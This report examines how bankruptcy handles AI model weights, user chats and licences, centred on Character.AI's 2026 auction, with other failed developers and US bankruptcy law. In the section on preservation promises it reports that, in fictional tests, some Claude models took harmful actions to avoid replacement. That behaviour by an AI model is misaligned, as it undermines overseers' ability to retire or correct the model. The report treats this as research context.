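The auction took place on 1 December, and the company announced the winners the next day. Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid worth more than $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The rest probably includes debts that the buyer would take over, as its opening offer did. Immersive Holdings came second and would buy the platform if the winner failed to complete the purchase.

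The purchase covers the website and mobile apps, the brand, the AI models, accounts with their chat histories, and 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure. With those contracts, Smirks and Pangs could leave the models on the machines where they already run, so the sale would not require new copies.

Disney won its licence at the opening price of $20 million. Its package excludes the app and users' chats.

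Competition more than doubled the cash that Smirks and Pangs had first offered, but the two winning bids still total only about $52 million, around 2% of the $2.7 billion that Google reportedly paid in its 2024 deal with Character.AI. This drop is a poor measure of how fast weights lose value, because Google also got key staff and Character.AI stopped developing its own models afterwards.

The price of the platform also doesn't show what the models alone were worth, because the buyer was paying for millions of users and a known brand as well. If it mainly wanted those, the models may have added little, since it could run the app on open models. Disney's bid is slightly better evidence that the technology had some value without the users, but the $20 million also bought legal claims.

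The cash from both sales comes to $44.7 million, less than the lowest estimate of the company's liabilities. The estate must also pay lawyers and advisers. If the company kept losing $8 million to $9 million a month after filing, it would lose more than $20 million by the end of December, when it expects to complete the sales. Creditors had good reason to want a fast auction, because every week spent examining the buyer would have left less money for them.

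### Who would have rights to the technology

If the judge approves both sales, three companies will have rights to technology that Character.AI developed. Character.AI built its later products on open models, which anyone can use.

| Holder | Type of right | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Non-exclusive licence from August 2024 | The language model technology that was "current" at the time |
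| Disney | Perpetual, non-exclusive licence | Certain intellectual property, but not the finished models, the app or the chats |
| Smirks and Pangs | Ownership | The company's AI models, brand, app, and adult users' accounts and chats |
| The public | Open licences | Base models from DeepSeek, Meta and others |

Smirks and Pangs would own the models, but it would not be the only company entitled to use the technology in them. It could grant further licences or sell the models again. Google and Disney could each build competing products within the limits of their licences. Google's licence terms are private, so outsiders can't tell whether its rights ever expire.

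The older models matter most for the spread of weights because Character.AI trained them itself before August 2024 and did not publish them, whereas its later models start from files that anyone can download. The *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* notice lists "AI models" among the assets without naming them, so it is unclear how many of the older ones are included. The notice also contains no commitment by the old company to erase its copies.

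By late 2026 those models were more than two years old and much less capable than models anyone could download for free. A careless owner could do little with them that it could not do with a newer open model. The conversations stored alongside them posed a more immediate danger and became the main subject of the dispute.

### The states' objections

Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia gave notice on 14 October, two days after the filing, that a sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". They reserved the right to object later but did not formally object to any sale in the notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states objected to Disney's licence on 11 November and to the Smirks and Pangs sale on 20 November. By then the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia and included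 both Republican and Democratic officials.

The proposed sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). Users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists or doctors. Some chats, including some with children, were sexually explicit. The records also contained internet addresses, which can reveal a rough location, and risk scores the company had given users it flagged.

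The account figures exceed the 12 million monthly users because people keep accounts they no longer use. The company put its current and past users worldwide at about 163 million. A sale would therefore affect many people who stopped using the app long ago and may not have heard about the bankruptcy.

The states argued that the company had promised not to do this. Its privacy policy read, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The U.S. trustee's office called the policy "ambiguous" and thought it might permit the sale of some chats, according to Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026). The office also quoted a chatbot that assured a user it would share nothing without permission. A chatbot's improvised answer may not bind the company, but it helps explain why people confided in the chatbots.

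The states also argued that several states' laws forbid the sale of sensitive chats, even if the policy permits it. They said the proposed contract would not require the buyer to follow the old policy or honour requests to delete data, and would allow it to pass the data on to someone else. Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America similarly warned the judge that advertising companies and data brokers could exploit the conversations.

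The states also asked the judge to exclude certain categories of sensitive data from the sale, along with any models trained on them. They cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data. Character.AI acknowledges in its documentation that it trains on users' conversations. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company trained on children's disclosures, did so without proper parental consent for those under 13, and concealed the practice.

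Jones supports the request and argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. Deleting a child's chats would not change a model already trained on them. The company had told its proposed buyer that it kept records of the sources of each model's transferred training data and the consents that applied. If those records are accurate, the judge could use them to identify the affected models. If they are incomplete, the judge would have to decide whether to exclude every model that might be affected from the sale.

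Excluding the models would hurt Smirks and Pangs less than most buyers, because it could download a new copy of an open model and adapt it without the disputed chats, although its characters might behave differently and users might notice. If a failed developer had trained all its models itself, a buyer would have no such replacement and might withdraw its bid.

### The privacy ombudsman and the company's reply

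The judge ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises a bankruptcy court on a sale of personal data. The U.S. trustee appointed Lucy L. Thomson on 18 November, which was also the general deadline for objections to the sales and 13 days before the auction.

Thomson's review covers more than the stored chats. Pennsylvania's attorney general said the ombudsman would review any sale involving accounts, sensitive information, AI-related assets or the operation of the platform. An ombudsman advises the judge but cannot block a sale.

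The company answered its critics in its announcement of 2 December, saying that the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer" because Smirks and Pangs intends to keep the app running. The data would move with the app so that users could still reach their characters and old conversations. Accounts of users under 18 and their associated data would not transfer. The company added that the buyer was committed to its existing safety and privacy standards.

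This reply answers part of the objection, because the sale terms specifically exclude minors' accounts, which the states had asked to have protected. The exclusion may have been a response to the states' pressure, since late-November reports of the proposed sale included the 2.1 million minors' accounts. Later coverage is inconsistent. The News International still counted all 21 million US accounts in the deal the day after the company said minors' accounts were excluded.

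The exclusion also leaves gaps. The states wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors, but excluding accounts "of" under-18 users may not cover people who have since turned 18. It would also miss children who gave a false age when they registered, unless the company had another way to identify them. And if about 2.1 million accounts are excluded, roughly 19 million US accounts could still transfer, many with conversations just as private.

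The buyer's intention to run the app is believable because the buyer is taking on 58 infrastructure contracts that a data broker would not need. But the business has been losing millions of dollars a month, and if the losses continue, the new owner may want to earn more from the data or sell the company again. The promise about standards protects users only if it appears in the contract or the judge's order, where someone can enforce it.

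### What the judge had still to decide

As of 6 December, the judge had not approved either sale or imposed any conditions on the final terms. The hearing had moved from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both sales around the end of the month.

The judge could approve the sales as proposed, approve them with limits on the data or the models, or reject them. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs fails, Immersive Holdings has the right to buy the platform. If nobody buys it, the company has said it will close the app, but someone would still have to decide whether to keep or erase the chats and the models.

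### Whether anyone asked about the safety of the models

The states did raise safety concerns, mainly about the product's effect on its users. The company had voluntarily restricted minors' access, and the coalition warned in its October notice that a new owner could reverse that decision, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In November the coalition argued that state laws on consumer protection and companion chatbots demand certain safeguards, and that no sale of the platform could go ahead without them.

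The buyer of any AI developer could drop the developer's voluntary limits in the same way. In this case, state law gave the attorneys general grounds to demand that some of those limits remain in place.

None of the reported objections concerned the security of the model files. The objectors did not ask how Smirks and Pangs would protect the weights from theft, whether it could publish them, or what someone could do with the models after removing their restrictions. The request to exclude models trained on sensitive chats came closest, but it was meant to protect the people in the data.

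That silence is easy to defend in Character.AI's case because its recent models were adapted from open ones. A thief would gain little beyond the adaptations and perhaps some traces of users' conversations. The objectors focused on the assets that could do the most harm.

### How far the case applies to more capable models

A developer of more capable models would probably attract richer bidders and closer government attention. Its weights might also never have left its own servers, in which case each new holder would matter more. Character.AI's case shows what ordinary bankruptcy procedure required of a buyer when there were no special rules for models. It can't show how a court would treat the sale of more capable models, and the judge had not yet finished with this sale.

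Smirks and Pangs became the lead bidder 11 days after it was formed. The judge required the name of its backer, and the two official objectors were satisfied once they had it. Judging whether a company can keep a dangerous model safe requires first knowing who owns it, then examining its security, investors and plans for the model. None of the reported conditions on the lead bidder required that examination.

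The objectors also had legal grounds that might be missing in other cases. Character.AI had made promises about personal data, and many of its users were children, which led to the ombudsman's appointment and brought 42 attorneys general into the case. If a bankrupt developer instead sold a model that was very good at finding software flaws, with no user accounts attached, the privacy concerns would mostly disappear. These objectors would then lose most of their grounds to act, although the model could be far more dangerous.

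The financial pressure would probably be greater too. A developer with larger computing bills would lose money faster, and its creditors would have more to gain from a high sale price. Among honest bidders, one that planned to drop costly safeguards could afford to offer more, and the usual auction rules would not penalize it for doing so.

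## Shutdowns, open releases and preservation of models

Character.AI's auction had a winner and a runner-up who were both willing to take over the app. Other failing companies find no one to take over their products, which then stop working. Their files pass to a trustee, stay on a server that someone has to keep paying for, or become public.

### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company, claimed that its neural network Natasha would make building an app as easy as ordering a pizza, according to BusinessCloud (2025). It raised more than $450 million and reached a valuation of $1.5 billion in 2023. It had overstated its projected 2024 sales by 300%, which contributed to its creditors' decision to seize most of its cash, according to Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025). Its chief executive said in a statement published by Silicon Canals that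 the seizure put the company in breach of a payment plan for $88 million in overdue Amazon cloud bills.

Builder.ai's parent company filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy in Delaware on 2 June 2025 (*In re Engineer.ai Corp.*, No. 25-10984), which put a trustee in charge of a well-known AI company. Allegations of fraud dominated the case, as Baker Donelson and Morgan Lewis both note, so it settled little about how courts treat models and datasets, including who owns weights and whether a buyer can take over an AI licence. It is also unclear how much of a model Builder.ai had, though its founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, denies that Natasha involved little or no automation.

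The chief executive promised to handle intellectual property and data "appropriately" and to support anyone interested in buying assets. The National (2025) reported that one customer asked on LinkedIn how the company would deliver the code for finished apps that customers had paid for. BusinessCloud later reported that, two months after the US filing, the company had still not appointed administrators in Britain, which left about 200 former staff unable to claim government redundancy payments. It also meant that no administrator there had taken charge of any code or models the British business might have held.

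### Robots, toys and dormant software

Closures of device makers are often better documented because customers own an object that stops working. Embodied made Moxie, a robot that helped children practise social and emotional skills and depended on the company's servers. After Embodied announced it would close, some parents offered to pay much higher subscription fees, and others suggested publishing the technology or buying the company, according to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*.

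Former engineers wrote OpenMoxie, a program that owners run on a home computer in place of Embodied's servers. It kept features such as daily missions and reading activities working. But according to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*, each robot first needed a final update, which owners had to install before the servers shut down on 30 January 2025. Embodied supplied the program "as is", without technical support or future fixes, and sent owners with questions to a Reddit group.

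OpenMoxie replaced server software, and Embodied's notice to owners, *OpenMoxie Release*, doesn't mention model weights. The engineers could prepare the robots only while the company's servers were still running, so a trustee who took over after the shutdown could not have done this.

Files can still change owners long after a product stops. Tangible Play, which made the Osmo learning toys, closed in April 2025 when its bankruptcy trustee couldn't find a viable bidder to run it. The trustee later sold the company's remaining intellectual property for $825,000, and the court approved the sale in November, according to ElevenFlo.

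A failed developer's files need to be guarded until a buyer is found. The administrators of LawBite, an online legal service in Britain, had found no buyer after 20 months for a platform that cost millions to build. They also said former employees had been accused of entering the dormant website, taking intellectual property and setting up a similar site, the Law Gazette reported. LawBite was not an AI developer, but stored weights could be stolen in the same way. A thief would copy the files and leave the originals in place, so an administrator might never notice.

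### Developers that published their work

There are few, if any, clear cases of a developer publishing private model weights as it closed. The nearest case is Kite, a San Francisco company founded in 2014 that made an AI assistant for programmers. It had 500,000 users who would not pay, and its founder, Adam Smith, estimated that building better models would cost about $100 million, according to Analytics Drift.

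Kite shut down in 2022 and published most of its code, including its desktop software and the crawler that collected programs from the code-sharing site GitHub. A copy of the published repository on SourceForge carries a BSD licence, which lets almost anyone reuse the code. Its description refers to a separate store of data files, but it is unclear from the description whether those files include trained models. Kite's assistant did its processing on users' own computers, according to DevClass' *Kite AI coding pulled down to earth*, so users would already have had copies of any models it needed. Publication therefore gave away less than it would have at a company that kept its models on its own servers.

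K-Scale Labs, which made humanoid robots, closed in November 2025 after failing to raise money. According to Mo in *Your Personal Open-Source Humanoid Robot for $8,999*, the company had more than 130 preorders, but customers had received only five robots. Its K-Bot was already open source, so the public had access to the design before the company closed.

Developers that expect to survive may have commercial reasons to publish weights. In July 2026, demand for Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeded the company's computing capacity. Scientific American explained that publishing the weights would let other companies run the model and spread its use beyond Moonshot's own machines. A closing developer is also short of computing power, but it has no future products that wider use of its model could promote.

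These cases are a biased sample. Outsiders hear about a closure when investors lose a lot of money, customers protest or a court publishes documents. A small developer that stops paying its cloud bill may leave no public trace, so outsiders don't learn whether the provider erased the weights or an engineer kept a copy. Former staff probably rescue products less often than the known cases suggest, and files are probably deleted or forgotten more often.

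### Who can authorise a release

Before filing for bankruptcy, a company can publish its model weights if its board approves, but only if it has the right to do so. Chafetz and colleagues point out that joint development can leave ownership unclear. An engineer who posts the files without authority is leaking them, even if they are trying to save the product.

A lender may also be able to block a model's release. Many loans give the lender a security interest, which is a claim on particular property if the borrower doesn't repay, and commonly forbid the borrower from giving that property away. Baker Donelson warns, however, that weights may not fit the standard descriptions of collateral. A lender could therefore discover too late that its claim doesn't cover the model.

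Directors of a nearly insolvent company take a personal risk if they release a valuable model for free. US bankruptcy law lets a trustee challenge certain transfers that an insolvent company made for too little in return during the two years before it filed for bankruptcy. A court could not reverse the release, so creditors would be more likely to pursue the directors.

After a Chapter 11 filing, the managers would need the judge's approval to give away a main asset, and in Chapter 7 the trustee decides. British administrators have similar control. At Humn.ai, which aimed to reduce accidents in vehicle fleets, they took over the company's "affairs, business and property", according to PwC's *Humn.ai Limited*.

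Creditors will usually object to a free release if the assets could be sold instead. They have less reason to object if nobody has bid, and a trustee may abandon property that is worth nothing to the estate. Supporters could also pay for the release. For example, people who owned Moxie robots could have bought the software and published it themselves if they had raised enough money.

Anyone who buys a failed developer's model at auction may publish weights that the developer had kept private, unless the contract or the court's order forbids it.

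### Arguments for and against publishing

The most immediate argument for releasing a model's weights is that people could keep using the model after its service closes. A newer model may not replace what they would otherwise lose. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examines 61,846 posts on X from a campaign to keep GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after users protested, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. The posts show that some people valued that model's particular behaviour and did not regard its successor as an adequate replacement. However, all the posts carried the campaign's hashtag, so they don't show what ordinary users wanted.

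Protest can persuade a solvent company to bring a model back, but it doesn't give a bankrupt company the money to run one. If users had the weights, they could find another host or run a small model themselves, though someone would still have to pay for the hardware.

Researchers can also use models that no longer interest customers. In *Scrapyard AI*, Böhlen and Krishna (2026) used Meta's Llama 4 and other older models to build a system that describes mining sites from satellite images. They argue that retired models often remain capable and cost less to run, but warn that access through a company's platform is unstable. Researchers who hold the weights themselves don't depend on that access.

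Publishing a model's weights also prevents a single owner from controlling the model. In an August letter, Microsoft (2026) argued that open weights increase competition among model developers and among suppliers of chips and cloud services. Microsoft sells cloud computing to companies that run such models, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. The argument is still relevant to a bankruptcy auction, where the richest bidder may be a large rival that wants to shut the model down.

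The main argument against release is that nobody can reverse it. People who download the weights can remove a model's safeguards, and a company that has shut down cannot fix faults they discover later. Anthropic, which keeps its own weights private, calls open models a "public good" if they lack dangerous capabilities. A failing developer may struggle to show that its model meets this condition, because thorough testing needs skilled staff and computing power.

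The danger of a release depends on what people can already download. Publishing outdated models like Character.AI's would add little danger. Publishing a model more capable than any open one would be worse than selling it to one careless company, because every careless or hostile group could then have it. Such a model would probably attract high bids, so creditors would oppose a free release. Their opposition would help keep the weights off the internet, but it would not ensure that the buyer was careful.

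### Escrow for customers

Escrow protects chosen customers without releasing a model to everyone. The developer deposits a copy of the model with an independent agent, and a contract lists the events that entitle a customer to receive it, such as insolvency or a long interruption of the service. Software companies have long done this with source code. The law firm Baker Donelson recommends extending it to model weights and writes that the practice is "gaining traction as vendor failures mount".

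A complete deposit includes the weights, the inference code and setup instructions, and the developer must replace the files whenever it updates the model. Someone should test the deposit before an emergency, because a failed developer may have no engineers left to explain what is missing. A similar deposit of their apps' code could have helped Builder.ai's customers.

Escrow also increases the number of copies. The agent holds one from the start, and if the developer fails, each customer with a right to the files may receive another. Some of them may have weaker security than the developer had. For a model that could do serious harm, a safer contract might let the agent or an approved cloud company run it for customers without handing over the files.

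### Promises to preserve old models

Financially healthy developers also retire some models. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on. The promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, said the steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

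Anthropic gave four reasons for preserving models. Some users value particular models, and researchers can learn from old ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other options, and Anthropic hoped preservation would make retirement less threatening to them. Its most speculative reason was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

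Storing a model's weights costs far less than keeping the model available. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its app, and to others on request. It has not promised to do this for every model, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models served, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A company in distress would probably cut such a service early.

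The 2025 wording leaves it unclear what would happen if Anthropic failed. A Chapter 11 filing would not end the company's existence, so the promise would still apply on its own terms. But the promise is a public policy statement that gives no outside party an explicit right to enforce it, and a court might let the company abandon it. A buyer of the whole company could change the policy, and a buyer of the weights alone would not be bound unless it agreed to be. If Anthropic were liquidated and dissolved, the minimum period would end.

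Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values the company wants its models to have, commits Anthropic to "try to find a way" to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. It allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete them. The statement doesn't name an archive or specify who would pay for one.

Both promises are meant to prevent deletion, but neither commits Anthropic to keeping the weights secret. A buyer could preserve every file and still sell copies to anyone. Keeping all its old models also leaves a developer with more weights that a trustee could sell or a thief could take. To make preservation outlast the company, a developer could arrange and pay for a secure archive while it is still solvent, under a contract that specifies who may use the models and who must approve any transfer.

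## How bankruptcy law treats weights, code and licences

If a developer signs a contract to preserve or guard its models and then goes bankrupt, the bankruptcy trustee may refuse to perform the contract. The trustee's powers come from the US Bankruptcy Code, which Congress enacted in 1978. Judges have not yet settled how the Code's rules on patents, software and other property apply to model weights.

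### What enters the estate

Under section 541 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, *Property of the estate* (2011), the estate includes every legal or equitable interest in property that the company had when it filed, wherever the property is and whoever holds it. Weights on a rented server therefore belong to the estate even though a cloud company owns the disk. The estate also includes the developer's rights over a copy on a former employee's laptop, and a trustee could sue to recover that copy.

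According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019), the limits on a developer's rights stay in force in bankruptcy. If a developer licensed medical records for research only, bankruptcy doesn't give it permission to sell them to an advertiser.

It is less clear whether such a limit also applies to a model trained on the records. Some data licences restrict the commercial use of anything built with the data. Chafetz and colleagues note that courts have not yet directly addressed what these restrictions mean for AI training.

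### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright would give the owner of weights the stronger protection, because the owner could sue anyone who copied the files, including people who had never dealt with the company. But American copyright requires a human author. Programmers write training code, and courts have protected software since the 1980s. Weights may not qualify, because a program adjusts billions of numbers until the model's predictions improve, and no engineer chooses any individual value.

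*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) considers weights unlikely to qualify for copyright, although there is no settled precedent. A developer could argue that its engineers made human decisions when they chose the data, network design and training schedule, but copyright protects what an author expresses, not the method or effort behind it.

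Trade secret law fits better. The federal definition, in OpenJurist's *18 USC 1839*, covers all forms of scientific and technical information, including "programs, or codes". The owner must take reasonable steps to keep the information secret and show that the information has economic value because it is secret. The second requirement is easy to meet for private weights that cost millions of dollars to train.

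Trade secret protection gives a trustee a financial reason to guard the files. If the trustee lets former staff keep their passwords, or shows the weights to bidders who have not signed confidentiality agreements, the estate may lose the right being sold. But the steps that count as "reasonable" for a struggling company may not stop a skilled thief, and once the sale closes, the estate no longer has a financial reason to protect the secret.

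Some parts of the Code protect only "intellectual property", so its definition of that term matters. The U.S. Congress (1988) added the definition, which is now section 101(35A). According to Cooley's *Section 101(35A) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2010), it has six entries:

- trade secrets
- inventions, processes, designs and plants that patent law protects
- patent applications
- plant varieties
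- works of authorship that copyright law protects
- mask works, which are the layouts of computer chips

The US Bankruptcy Code's list of intellectual property covers each item only to the extent that other law protects it. Secret weights probably qualify as trade secrets, and training code as a work of authorship. Published weights are no longer secret, so they would probably qualify only if copyright covers them. The list omits trademarks, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's name. A customer's right to send requests to a model on the developer's servers is mainly a right to a service, so the list probably doesn't cover that either.

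### Licences the developer depends on

Under Section 365 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt company can, with the court's approval, either keep an executory contract ("assume" it) or refuse to perform it ("reject" it). To keep a contract, the company must generally cover any missed payments and give adequate assurance that it will perform in future.

The company can then transfer ("assign") the contract to a buyer, usually even if the contract forbids transfers. The other side usually cannot cancel just because the company filed for bankruptcy. A buyer can therefore take over a cheap computing contract that the cloud company would rather renegotiate.

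Section 365(c)(1) makes an exception for contracts in which the identity of the other party matters. A theatre that hires a famous singer, for example, need not accept a substitute. If the law outside bankruptcy lets one side refuse a substitute, the bankrupt company needs that side's consent to transfer the contract. Courts generally treat non-exclusive patent and copyright licences this way, because the owner has an interest in choosing who uses its work. Licences of secret weights are newer, but the owner's interest in choosing who receives the files is at least as strong.

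Courts disagree about whether the exception also prevents a company from keeping a licence for its own use. The statute bars the company from assuming "or" assigning such a contract. Judges who apply the "hypothetical test" read those words literally and ask whether the licensor could refuse a transfer to a hypothetical third party. If it could, the company can't keep the licence without the licensor's consent, even if it never planned to transfer it. According to Morgan Lewis, the federal appeals courts for the Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits follow this test. The Third Circuit includes Delaware, where Character.AI and Builder.ai filed.

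The First and Fifth Circuits use the "actual test", under which judges ask whether the company actually intends to transfer the licence. Supporters argue that a licensor loses nothing if the same company carries on under the same terms, but that company may have a new owner. In *Institut Pasteur v. Cambridge Biotech* (1997), the First Circuit let a company keep its patent licences while selling all its shares to a direct competitor of the licensor.

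A New York bankruptcy court took an intermediate position in *In re Footstar* (2005). It held that existing managers may keep such a licence but not transfer it, and that a trustee may neither keep nor transfer it.

A Delaware developer whose product runs on another firm's closed model could therefore lose the product by filing for bankruptcy. The model's owner might refuse consent to get a higher fee or to remove a competitor. In Chapter 7, a contract also lapses unless the trustee assumes it within 60 days or persuades the court to allow more time. A trustee unfamiliar with AI might not realise that a base model licence matters until the deadline has passed.

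The consent rule is useful for safety because it is one of the few parts of bankruptcy law that let someone outside the sale keep a model from a particular buyer. But it covers only models that the bankrupt company licensed from someone else, and the licensor can sell its consent.

A developer that built on open weights faces less risk. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found that 61.4% had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. These allow almost any use, including by a buyer. Another 17.8% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use. A buyer of a model built on one of these would also have to follow those rules, if a court found them enforceable.

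### Licences the developer has granted

The position is reversed when the bankrupt company granted the licence. In *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985), the Fourth Circuit held that a bankrupt patent owner could reject a licence and take back the right to use the invention. A licensee could then lose technology it had built a business on, even if it had paid every bill. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n).

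Under that section, a licensee of intellectual property can respond to a rejection by treating the licence as over and claiming damages, or by keeping its rights as they stood just before the bankruptcy for the rest of the contract, including any extensions it is entitled to. If it keeps its rights, it must continue to pay all its royalties and can't deduct the cost of services the company no longer provides. It can still enforce a promise of exclusivity, but it can't make the company perform its other duties.

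This is good protection for a licensee that has a copy of the weights. The licensee can keep running the model but has no right to updates, repairs or technical help. A licensee that never received the copy its contract entitles it to can demand in writing that the trustee hand over the estate's copy. The trustee also must not interfere with a contractual right to get the files from someone else, which supports escrow arrangements.

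Section 365(n) doesn't help much if the customer only sends requests to the developer's servers. Even if the contract included a licence and the customer retained it, the estate would not have to keep the servers running.

In *Mission Product v. Tempnology*, the Supreme Court extended the main principle beyond the six kinds of intellectual property. Tempnology made cooling exercise clothing under the brand name Coolcore, and in 2012 it gave Mission a non-exclusive licence to use the trademarks. It filed for bankruptcy in 2015, rejected the agreement and argued that Mission could no longer use the name. Tempnology reasoned that Congress must have wanted trademark licensees to lose their rights, because section 365(n) leaves out trademarks.

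The Court disagreed, because section 365 defines rejection as a breach of contract. Justice Kagan gave the example of a dealer that leases a photocopier to a law firm and promises to service it. If the dealer stops servicing it, the firm can sue for damages or end the deal, but the dealer can't use its own breach to take the machine back. Similarly, a bankrupt licensor can stop performing but can't cancel rights it has already granted. If the dealer were bankrupt, the firm would probably recover only cents on the dollar in damages, because its claim would rank with those of ordinary unsecured creditors.

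This rule matters where weights don't fit the Code's definition of intellectual property. Even if a judge decided that neither copyright nor trade secret law protects a model, the licensee's contract rights would normally survive rejection. Justice Sotomayor added in a separate opinion that special contract terms or state law could change the result. She also noted that trademark licensees, unlike section 365(n) licensees, may be able to deduct damages from their payments. A company with a licence to both a model and its brand name could therefore have different remedies for each.

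A licence is not executory if the licensee has paid in full and neither side still owes anything substantial. The bankrupt company then has nothing to reject, and the licence continues. Google's 2024 licence from Character.AI might be non-executory, but its terms are private. If OpenAI were in financial distress, it would have similar difficulty escaping Microsoft's rights to its models.

A sale "free and clear" of other claims could still threaten a licensee's rights. In *Precision Industries v. Qualitech Steel* (2003), the Seventh Circuit held that a tenant lost its lease because it had not objected to such a sale. But a New Jersey bankruptcy court held in *In re Crumbs Bake Shop* (2014) that a sale could not end licensees' rights without their consent. A careful licensee would object before the hearing and ask the judge to write its rights into the sale order.

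These rules protect businesses that relied on a licence, but they also make it hard to reduce the number of companies holding a model. A cautious buyer can't use the bankruptcy to recall copies that the developer licensed out years earlier.

### Lenders' claims on weights

Lenders often take a security interest in everything a startup owns. State law governs these interests, mainly through Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in some form. Weights most likely count as "general intangibles", Article 9's residual category, which includes software, because they are not goods or money.

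The lender normally has to file a public notice as well. For a registered copyright, courts have required the lender to record its claim at the federal Copyright Office. Doubt over whether copyright protects weights could therefore leave a lender unsure where to file. If it files in the wrong place, a trustee may be able to cancel its priority, leaving it to share what is left with the other unsecured creditors.

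Since 2022, the Uniform Commercial Code has also included rules for digital assets that one person can control exclusively, such as cryptocurrency. Chafetz and colleagues mention these rules in connection with AI assets, but ordinary weight files don't fit them well because a lender that holds one copy can't stop someone with another copy from using it.

A lender's security interest covers only what the borrower owns. If a model depends on someone else's base model, the lender has a claim on the borrower's part of the model and on any licence rights the borrower can transfer. Chafetz and colleagues warn that unclear ownership may also make it harder for the developer to borrow during bankruptcy. A developer that can't borrow has to sell faster and may have to accept the first buyer with cash.

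Lenders can also force a transfer without a bankruptcy. If a borrower defaults, Article 9 lets a secured lender take the collateral and sell it privately or at auction, as long as the sale is commercially reasonable. No judge has to approve the buyer first. A bankruptcy filing stops this process through the automatic stay, so a sale of weights can get more scrutiny in bankruptcy than outside it.

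### Whether a court can prefer a safer buyer

Section 363 has no general test for choosing a buyer, so judges developed one. In *In re Lionel Corp.* (1983), the federal appeals court in New York required a good business reason for selling major assets before creditors had voted on a reorganisation plan. Courts elsewhere adopted similar tests and also look for fair notice, an adequate price and good faith. They generally defer to the company's or trustee's business judgment on other matters.

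A careful buyer might win with a lower bid if regulators were likely to challenge a rival's purchase, since its own would be more certain to close. Accepting a lower bid solely to make the public safer is harder to justify, because creditors would be paying for a benefit that goes to everyone else.

*In Re Cult Awareness Network, Inc* (Barliant, 1997) involved a similar conflict in a Chicago bankruptcy court. The Cult Awareness Network collected information about religious groups that it considered cults, and went bankrupt after losing a lawsuit. A former leader offered $9,000 for its name, some office equipment and several pending lawsuits, but another bidder won with $20,000. The organisation then objected that the winner was a Scientologist and that its opponents should not be allowed to buy its identity. Judge Barliant ruled that the organisation had no standing to object and approved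 the sale.

A second dispute concerned the organisation's files, which named people who feared harassment if the groups they had complained about obtained the files. A bidder offered $75,000 and promised to cover the trustee's legal costs. The trustee wanted to give the files up instead, because defending the first sale had already cost almost $20,000 and people were threatening new lawsuits. The judge agreed, reasoning that a trustee "must make a purely economic judgment".

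The $75,000 sale failed only because the objectors made it too expensive by threatening litigation, which the judge called offensive. The case suggests that people worried about a model's buyer will do better if they can show that the sale would cost the estate money, for instance through fines, delay or lawsuits. A general warning about misuse gives a trustee less reason to turn down cash.

A federal court in New Jersey accepted in *In re United Healthcare System* (1997) that a bankrupt non-profit hospital company could consider public health as well as price when it chose a buyer. The company had a charitable purpose, which an ordinary business lacks. Some AI developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Such a developer could argue that its purpose still counts in bankruptcy. But these corporations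 also have shareholders and lenders who expect to be paid. The argument would also be much weaker under a Chapter 7 trustee, whose statutory job is to turn property into money.

A buyer must still obey other laws. The Supreme Court noted in *Mission Product* that bankruptcy doesn't exempt a company from the burdens that general law places on property owners. If a statute forbids a transfer, for example of some personal data, it does so however high the bid. Where no statute applies, a judge worried about security could ask the parties to add conditions to the sale, which would be easier for a seller with several bidders than for a seller with one.

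### Abandoning weights that nobody buys

Under section 554 (U.S. Code, *Abandonment of property of the estate*, 2023), a trustee may abandon property that is burdensome or has little value to the estate. In this legal sense, abandoned property normally goes back to the bankrupt company, which may have no staff or money by then, and nobody necessarily deletes it.

Old weights would often qualify, since storage costs money and outdated models may have no buyers. In *In re Ditech Holding Corporation* (2023), Judge Garrity approved a request of this kind from what remained of a mortgage company. The company was storing about 135,000 boxes of documents and tapes for roughly $570,000 a year, and access to old emails cost another $250,000. The judge let it dispose of the boxes and stop paying for the emails, but it kept the records it needed for unresolved claims, taxes and other duties.

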